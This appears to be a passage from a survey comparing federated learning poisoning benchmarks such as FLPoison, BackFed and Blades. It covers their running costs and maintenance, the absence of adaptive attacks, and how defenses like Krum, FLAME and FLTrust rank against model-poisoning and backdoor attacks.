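The main experiments with Blades, FLPoison, BackFed and TFLlib use the Dirichlet partition when they split a dataset unevenly. Zhang and colleagues considered the Fang partition for FLPoison but chose Dirichlet because it is more widely used. To compare a suite's results with those of older papers that used the Fang partition, researchers may have to add that partition themselves.

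### What a benchmark costs to run

FLPoison's published results include two controls, plain averaging and training without an attack, that aren't counted in its 2,040 settings. With these controls, there are 18 aggregation rules and 16 attack conditions. Across two datasets, two training algorithms and two data splits, the full grid would have 2,304 runs. If each run took an hour on one graphics card, the grid would take 96 days.

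Li and colleagues ran about 1,500 trials with Blades, training for 2,000 rounds with FedSGD and 400 with FedAvg. FedAvg still took more computation because each of the 60 clients took 20 local steps per round, for a total of 480,000 training steps, compared with 120,000 for FedSGD. FedAvg reduces communication, but that saves almost nothing when all the clients run on the same machine.

Dao and colleagues report that BackFed ran more than seven times as fast as FLPoison on four graphics cards when 100 clients per round trained on CIFAR-10. BackFed trains several clients at once, while FLPoison trains them one after another. If FLPoison used only one card at a time, a researcher with four cards could run four FLPoison experiments at once, and BackFed would finish a whole benchmark only about twice as fast. The advantage would probably be smaller still at BackFed's default of ten clients per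 round, because it grows with the number of clients.

ByzFL can run several training runs in parallel, which suits a large grid of experiments. Blades can divide one graphics card among several clients, so it can simulate many clients on ordinary hardware.

BackFed also saves time by supplying models that honest clients have already trained. On CIFAR-10, this saves 2,000 of the 2,900 rounds a full experiment would otherwise need.

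### Upkeep and support in general frameworks

A suite's name doesn't identify the exact code behind a result. The installation instructions for Blades have users copy the current repository, so two groups that installed it a year apart may have different versions. Dao and colleagues refer readers to files in BackFed's repository for the detailed settings of each attack and defense. If someone changes those files, they no longer show the settings used for the published results. A paper that uses a suite should therefore give the exact version of the code and include its own settings files.

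Suites also depend on other software. Blades and BackFed both use Ray, a system for running Python programs in parallel, and a change in Ray can break an older suite until somebody updates it. FedSecurity is part of FedML's code, so its upkeep depends on that project. TFLlib is still unfinished, and Chen and colleagues left a planned evaluation of privacy attacks out of their paper because it wasn't complete. Before choosing a suite, researchers should check when its code last changed and whether they can reproduce one of its published results.

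All six suites assume a central server, so they don't cover decentralized federated learning, in which clients send updates directly to one another and each has to defend itself.

Researchers can also add attacks and defenses to a general framework. Chen and colleagues list five academic frameworks and find robust aggregation rules only in Flower, which has Krum and Bulyan. They list no security features for FedML, which must be a mistake or out of date, because FedSecurity adds both rules and many others to it.

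A post on Flower's discussion forum proposes adding standard attacks and a systematic way to evaluate defenses. It asks users which attacks should come first and how to measure detection and damage consistently. It mentions backdoors, scaling, label flipping and Byzantine attacks, but not attacks designed against a particular defense.

### The missing adaptive attacker

None of the suites supplies an attack designed for each of its defenses, which is their biggest gap. BackFed's threat model rules out such attacks because its attackers don't know the server's aggregation rule. FLPoison includes the Krum version of the Fang attack, but no equivalent for defenses such as FLAME or DeepSight.

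The Blades documentation lists one adaptive attack, DistanceMaximization. It appears to be Min-Max, because its entry cites the paper that introduced Min-Max and matches the description in Li and colleagues' paper. Min-Max works the same way whatever defense the server uses, so it is not adaptive in the sense used here.

Li and colleagues wrote an adaptive attack against one defense, SignGuard, which groups updates by their proportions of positive and negative values and keeps the largest group. In the altered attack, the malicious clients reverse half of the signs without changing these proportions, and their updates get past SignGuard. SignGuard had stopped the original versions of ALIE and Min-Max, so testing it only against the standard attacks would have made it look safer than it was.

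ByzFL comes closest to a standard adaptive component, because its Opt-ALIE and Opt-IPM attacks run the server's own aggregation rule while searching for the most damaging strength. But they adjust only the strength of a fixed attack, so the search can't produce a different kind of attack, such as reversing half of the signs to get past SignGuard. They also maximize damage in the current round instead of over all of training.

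Users could add better adaptive attacks to Blades and FedSecurity without a new kind of software, because attack code in both suites can already read all the clients' updates before the server combines them. An attack could run a copy of the defense on each candidate update. The harder part, as Tramèr and colleagues pointed out for adversarial examples, is studying each defense and working out how to get past it. A suite could ask anyone who contributes a defense to contribute an attack on it as well, though the contributor would have little incentive to make that attack strong.

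## Which defenses do the benchmarks rank highest, and do the rankings agree?

FLPoison, BackFed and Blades each report results for enough defenses to rank them. Their rankings agree fairly well on weak defenses, such as the trimmed mean against backdoors, but much less on strong ones. FLTrust is clearly the best defense against model poisoning in FLPoison, but the other two benchmarks don't report results for it. Krum does well against repeated backdoor attacks in both FLPoison and BackFed. FLAME ranks near the top in FLPoison but does worse than no defense in BackFed's main test.

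### FLPoison's results

Zhang and colleagues ran 15 attacks against 17 defenses on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with FedSGD and FedOpt, on evenly and unevenly spread data. The table gives each rule's average over the two algorithms and the two data splits. The accuracy columns cover the eight model poisoning attacks, and the success columns cover the other seven, most of which plant backdoors. A dash means the runs ended in errors.

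| Aggregation rule | Accuracy under model poisoning, MNIST | Same, CIFAR-10 | Attack success rate, MNIST | Same, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLTrust | 92.0% | 72.0% | 18.8% | 46.3% |
| DnC | 83.3% | 69.8% | 53.2% | 17.6% |
| Norm clipping | 77.9% | 65.4% | 75.6% | 54.5% |
| FLAME | 76.6% | 67.4% | 22.2% | 17.9% |
| SignGuard | 74.2% | 65.6% | 33.6% | 37.3% |
| Auror | 73.8% | 55.8% | 42.1% | 26.5% |
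| Median | 72.5% | 68.8% | 42.4% | 54.5% |
| FoolsGold | 70.3% | – | 47.9% | – |
| CRFL | 68.9% | 51.4% | 76.0% | 63.4% |
| Centered clipping | 66.8% | 61.9% | 74.1% | 59.8% |
| DeepSight | 66.3% | 52.9% | 35.7% | – |
| Plain averaging | 62.4% | 57.2% | 76.7% | 57.9% |
| Geometric median | 59.5% | 66.8% | 62.5% | 51.7% |
| Trimmed mean | 59.1% | 61.8% | 69.2% | 62.2% |
| Krum | 58.4% | 60.2% | 29.1% | 9.0% |
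| Multi-Krum | 57.2% | 64.6% | 32.5% | 8.6% |
| Bulyan | 56.4% | 63.0% | 27.8% | 11.3% |
| Bucketing | 38.5% | 41.1% | 81.2% | 63.1% |

Auror finds the parameters on which clients split into two distinct groups and treats the clients in the larger group as honest. CRFL clips the shared model and adds noise to it, which provably prevents a small enough backdoor from changing a prediction.

FLTrust ranks first against model poisoning on both datasets and loses the least accuracy on uneven data. On MNIST with FedSGD, its accuracy fell from 95.4% on even data to 88.3% on uneven data, while DnC's fell from 95.1% to 66.1% and FLAME's from 94.4% to 55.0%. FLTrust's server has clean data with the same distribution as the clients' data, so its reference update doesn't depend on how the data is split among clients.

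This advantage makes the comparison uneven. Dao and colleagues assume in BackFed that the server has no clean data, which rules out FLTrust and leaves DnC ranked first. A server with clean data could also train a model alone, with no clients and so no attackers. Zhang and colleagues don't report how accurate that model would be, so it isn't clear how much of the 92.0% depends on federated learning.

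Further down, the order changes a lot between the two datasets. Without FoolsGold, the rank correlation between the two accuracy columns is 0.58, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Among these 17 rules, FLTrust, DnC and FLAME keep their places, but Multi-Krum rises from 15th on MNIST to 8th on CIFAR-10 and Auror falls from 6th to 14th.

Six defenses did worse than plain averaging on MNIST, including Krum, Multi-Krum, Bulyan and bucketing (which the suite combines with Krum). Because the suite's Fang attack appears to be aimed at Krum, these four probably faced a harder test than FLAME and SignGuard.

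Bucketing's last place may also come from its setup. Krum requires more than 2f + 2 updates, where f is the number of malicious clients. If the server averages 20 updates in pairs, Krum receives ten, which is too few if four or more clients are malicious.

### The same defenses with another training algorithm

The overall averages do not show the large differences between FedSGD and FedOpt. The table gives each rule's accuracy under model poisoning on unevenly split CIFAR-10 and its rank among the 16 rules with results for both.

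| Rule | FedSGD | FedOpt |
|---|---|---|
| FLTrust | 69.3% (1st) | 70.8% (6th) |
| Norm clipping | 63.5% (2nd) | 67.6% (9th) |
| Median | 61.0% (4th) | 71.0% (5th) |
| DnC | 52.3% (7th) | 75.4% (1st) |
| Plain averaging | 51.1% (9th) | 56.8% (15th) |
| Multi-Krum | 46.0% (11th) | 71.5% (3rd) |
| SignGuard | 44.5% (12th) | 72.8% (2nd) |
| Bulyan | 43.3% (14th) | 71.4% (4th) |

Multi-Krum, SignGuard and Bulyan do worse than plain averaging with FedSGD but beat it by about 15 points with FedOpt. FLTrust scores about the same with either, but with FedOpt it falls behind five defenses that, unlike FLTrust, need no clean data. The top six defenses with FedOpt are within 5 points of one another, so repeated runs could easily reorder them.

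Zhang and colleagues explain that several local steps even out small deviations and amplify large ones, which makes attackers easier to detect. The FedOpt models also trained for longer, with 500 rounds of 5 local passes compared with 800 rounds of FedSGD. Strict filters slow training, so some of the gain may come from giving the models under those defenses time to finish.

Their conclusion that almost no defense is robust on uneven data fits the FedSGD results better than the FedOpt results. With FedOpt on CIFAR-10, DnC's accuracy was 76.5% on even data and 75.4% on uneven data. On MNIST, however, it fell from 97.6% to 74.5%.

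### Why crude attacks rank so high

Random noise, sign flipping and the Fang attack are the strongest model poisoning attacks overall in FLPoison. The first two are surprising, since many defenses can easily remove updates that are obviously wrong.

Averaging explains much of this, because some of the averaged defenses can't remove extreme updates. On CIFAR-10, noise lowered average accuracy by 21 points. About six failures among the 17 rules would account for that drop, if noise reduced those six to guessing, at 10% accuracy, and had no effect on the other eleven. An attack that lowered every rule's accuracy by 10 points would look about half as strong, even though it would also work against the eleven rules that noise didn't affect. An operator who already uses Krum learns little from an attack's average effect on FoolsGold and Auror.

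Results also depend on the share of malicious clients. In a separate test on MNIST with 50 clients, Zhang and colleagues raised the number of malicious clients from 5 to 24. Accuracy fell by about 35 points with Krum and 20 with FLAME, but only by about 1 with FLTrust and DnC. Krum's proof requires more than 2f + 2 clients when f are malicious, so it just fails to apply with 24 malicious clients out of 50. DnC looks much better here than in the main table, where its accuracy averages 83.3%. This is probably because the test used only noise, sign flipping and the Fang attack, and left out the attacks that stay closest to honest updates.

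### Backdoors in FLPoison

The ranking for backdoors is quite different. Krum, Multi-Krum and Bulyan, which did badly against model poisoning on MNIST, held attack success on CIFAR-10 to about 10%. That is close to the rate expected with no attack, since a model with 62% accuracy that spreads its errors evenly over the other nine classes would predict the attacker's chosen class on about 4% of inputs.

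FLAME is the only defense that keeps the attack success rate below 25% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. FLTrust is best on MNIST, but attacks succeed against it 46.3% of the time on CIFAR-10. Krauß and Dmitrienko likewise got backdoors past FLTrust on CIFAR-10. Norm clipping ranks third against model poisoning on MNIST but does almost nothing against backdoors.

With uneven data, the average attack success rate against Krum on MNIST rose from 16% to 42%. On CIFAR-10, it stayed near 10%, but the model's accuracy under these attacks fell from 74% to 50%. The success rate against FLAME on MNIST rose from 9% to 35%, while the rate against FLTrust didn't rise.

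Zhang and colleagues recommend Krum and Multi-Krum as baselines for tests with data poisoning and FLAME for tests with model poisoning. This is good advice, but a high rank in their benchmark is weak evidence of security because none of the backdoors targeted a particular defense. Targeted attacks by Fenaux and colleagues broke Krum with one malicious client among 20 and FLAME with two.

### BackFed's results with random selection

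In the main CIFAR-10 tests by Dao and colleagues, 10 of the 100 clients were malicious and the server picked 10 clients at random each round, so most rounds had no more than two attackers. The table gives attack success rates averaged over the last 30 rounds of the attack. The last column covers a different attack, in which the malicious clients take part in a single round and enlarge their updates.

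| Defense | Fixed trigger, CIFAR-10 | A3FL, CIFAR-10 | Fixed trigger, FEMNIST | Single round, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 5.1% | 31.9% | 0.2% | 75.8% |
| Robust learning rate | 11.3% | 64.5% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Multi-Krum | 12.2% | 60.5% | – | – |
| RFLBAT | 39.0% | 93.8% | – | – |
| Norm clipping | 48.9% | 90.0% | 66.9% | 0.0% |
| FLDetector | 51.9% | 93.5% | – | – |
| Plain averaging | 58.2% | 96.9% | 65.2% | 99.4% |
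| Median | 59.5% | 98.9% | 26.4% | 49.8% |
| DeepSight | 68.2% | 96.9% | – | – |
| Geometric median | 81.0% | 99.4% | 99.4% | 23.3% |
| BackdoorIndicator | 81.6% | 17.2% | – | – |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6% | 100.0% | 85.6% | 0.8% |
| FLAME | 84.2% | 99.6% | – | – |
| FoolsGold | 86.5% | 100.0% | 98.3% | 100.0% |

RFLBAT reduces the updates to a few dimensions and then clusters them. A dash means the paper gives no success rate for that case.

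Krum is the best defense against the fixed trigger on CIFAR-10 and second to BackdoorIndicator against A3FL, but it is among the worst in the last column. Norm clipping shows the reverse pattern because it limits long updates, which the repeated attacks don't send. The robust learning rate defense does well in three of the four columns, but, as described earlier, the backdoor success rate against it had high peaks, and it ruined a FEMNIST model trained from scratch. Krum reduced accuracy less on the same FEMNIST test, to 68.2% compared with 74.8% for plain averaging.

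Six of the 13 defenses made the fixed trigger clearly more successful than plain averaging did. A defense can cause this by discarding honest updates, which gives the remaining malicious ones more weight. On CIFAR-10, IBA succeeded 100% of the time against every defense except robust learning rate, which weakened the attack but did not stop it.

The order also changes when defenses are judged by how long the backdoor lasts after the attack. The fixed trigger kept working more than half the time for 263 rounds with plain averaging, 127 with norm clipping, 70 with the geometric median and 6 with the median. A company that trains its model continuously might prefer the median to plain averaging, although the two are nearly equal in the first column.

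Dao and colleagues simplify their results when they summarize the detectors. They write that Multi-Krum reduced the success rates of three attacks to below 20%, but the edge-case backdoor still succeeded 35.4% of the time. They also write that A3FL and IBA defeat every detector, although A3FL succeeded only 17.2% of the time against BackdoorIndicator. That exception probably matters little, because BackdoorIndicator flagged nearly every client in those rounds, and a model hardly changes when the server rejects almost every update.

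### Blades and ByzFL

In the Blades benchmark, Li and colleagues compared six defenses against six untargeted attacks, with up to 40% of clients malicious. DnC, SignGuard and ClippedClustering generally did better than the median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median. ClippedClustering shortens long updates, groups the updates by direction and keeps the larger group. It was the most consistent defense when clients took 20 local steps per round. Three of the Blades researchers had proposed ClippedClustering in an earlier paper, so this ranking, unlike FLPoison's, comes partly from the designers of its top defense.

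The strongest attacks differed from those in FLPoison. With FedSGD, label flipping and sign flipping did little against most of the defenses, while ALIE and Min-Max did serious damage, especially on CIFAR-10. With FedAvg, ALIE and Min-Max were weaker and sign flipping was much stronger. On FashionMNIST, all six defenses withstood sign flipping by 30% of clients with FedSGD, but with FedAvg, 15% disrupted four of them and 5% was enough to defeat DnC.

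Blades also shows that settings outside the aggregation rule can matter more than the rule. On FashionMNIST, Li and colleagues added noise to protect the clients' privacy, with a smaller privacy budget ε meaning more noise. The defenses did about as well at ε = 100 as without noise, but at ε = 1 all of them fell to nearly random guessing when 10% of clients were malicious. In another test, client momentum, which averages each client's gradients over time, consistently improved the defenses against ALIE, while server momentum hardly helped.

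Four of the defenses also failed against random noise on FashionMNIST when only 10% of clients were malicious. Li and colleagues traced part of the problem to the honest clients, whose gradients exploded after the noise shifted the model. Clipping the gradients or adding batch normalization, which rescales the values inside the network, reduced the problem. A defense may therefore look weak against noise partly because of the honest clients' training code.

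The ByzFL paper doesn't rank defenses. González and colleagues give one worked example, which applies clipping and nearest-neighbor mixing before the trimmed mean, with ten honest clients that have very uneven data and two malicious clients. The closest thing to a ranking of ByzFL's methods is the MNIST test by Allouah, Gupta and colleagues described earlier, in which nearest-neighbor mixing improved all four rules. FLPoison doesn't include mixing, so its low rank for the trimmed mean applies only to that rule on its own.

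### Where the rankings agree and where they reverse

The table covers defenses with results in at least two suites. "Model poisoning" and "backdoors" refer to the two halves of FLPoison's results.

| Defense | Zhang and colleagues, FLPoison | Dao and colleagues, BackFed | Li and colleagues, Blades | Agreement, and what could explain a difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | Weak against model poisoning, strong against backdoors | Strong against repeated attacks, weak after a single round on CIFAR-10 | – | Agree on repeated backdoors |
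| Multi-Krum | Same as Krum | Best detector on CIFAR-10, poor on FEMNIST | – | Agree on CIFAR-10 |
| Median | Third against model poisoning on CIFAR-10, little help there against backdoors | Little help on CIFAR-10 | One of the weaker rules | Agree on backdoors, reverse on model poisoning: strength of ALIE |
| Trimmed mean | Close to plain averaging | Worse than plain averaging in repeated attacks | One of the weaker rules | Mostly agree |
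| Geometric median | Slightly better than plain averaging against backdoors | Much worse in repeated attacks | One of the weaker rules | Reverse on backdoors: client selection or server learning rate |
| Norm clipping | Little help against backdoors | Little help, except against enlarged updates | – | Agree |
| FoolsGold | Low accuracy under backdoors on MNIST | Worse than plain averaging | – | Agree on backdoors |
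| DeepSight | Good against backdoors on MNIST, errors on CIFAR-10 | Good detector on FEMNIST, poor on CIFAR-10 | – | Agree that the dataset matters |
| FLAME | Strong overall | Worse than plain averaging on CIFAR-10 | – | Reverse: client selection or clustering settings |
| DnC | Second against model poisoning | – | Strong with FedSGD, can fail with FedAvg | Reverse with several local steps: version of sign flipping |
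| SignGuard | Upper half, better with FedOpt | – | Strong with FedSGD, weaker with FedAvg | Reverse with several local steps, same reason |
| Bucketing | Last | – | Below the six main defenses | Agree |
| Centered clipping | Middle | – | Below the six main defenses | Agree |

FLAME's ranking reverses most sharply between benchmarks. In FLPoison's test with up to 24 attackers among 50 clients, it held up best of four defenses against data poisoning. In BackFed's rounds with at least one attacker, about 15% of updates were malicious, but only 4.1% of the updates FLAME removed were, so removing clients at random would have worked better. A stronger attacker can't be the reason, given the FLPoison result. One possible reason is that FLAME has only ten updates to cluster in BackFed, while every client takes part in FLPoison. Dao and colleagues also warn that the clustering is sensitive to its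 minimum group size, and that a bad choice can make it misclassify honest updates. Running FLAME in BackFed with all clients selected would show whether client selection or the minimum group size is responsible.

The disagreement over DnC and SignGuard probably arises because the two benchmarks use the same name for different attacks. In Blades, a sign-flipping client reverses its gradient at each of 20 local steps. Each step starts from a worse model than the last, and the final update can become very large. In FLPoison, the attacker reverses only the final update. The two attacks are similar with one local step but very different with many. Consistent with this, sign flipping became stronger with more local steps in Blades and weaker in FLPoison, where average accuracy on evenly split MNIST rose from 51.5% with FedSGD to 81.4% with FedOpt.

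The median's rank depends on ALIE. In FLPoison, ALIE hardly affected accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the average accuracy there is almost no evidence of how well a rule resists the attack. The sample code in Blades moves each value by one standard deviation, while the formula that Zhang and colleagues use gives about 0.26 standard deviations for 60 clients with 12 malicious. If the Blades experiments used the same strength as the sample code, the attack was nearly four times as strong as the formula would make it, which would help explain why the median looked so much worse in Blades. A weaker attack in FLPoison could also make DnC look better there, since DnC was vulnerable to ALIE in Blades.

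Rankings can change with the data even when there is no attack. *A Comparative Study of Federated Learning Aggregation Strategies* (Makris, Dousis and colleagues, 2026) compared widely used aggregation rules on evenly and unevenly split image datasets, measuring accuracy, loss and the time for aggregation, training and communication. The trade-offs between the rules varied with the dataset and the split. An operator therefore has to measure how a defense affects accuracy and speed without an attack, on data like the operator's own, even when several benchmark suites agree on how well the defense resists attacks.
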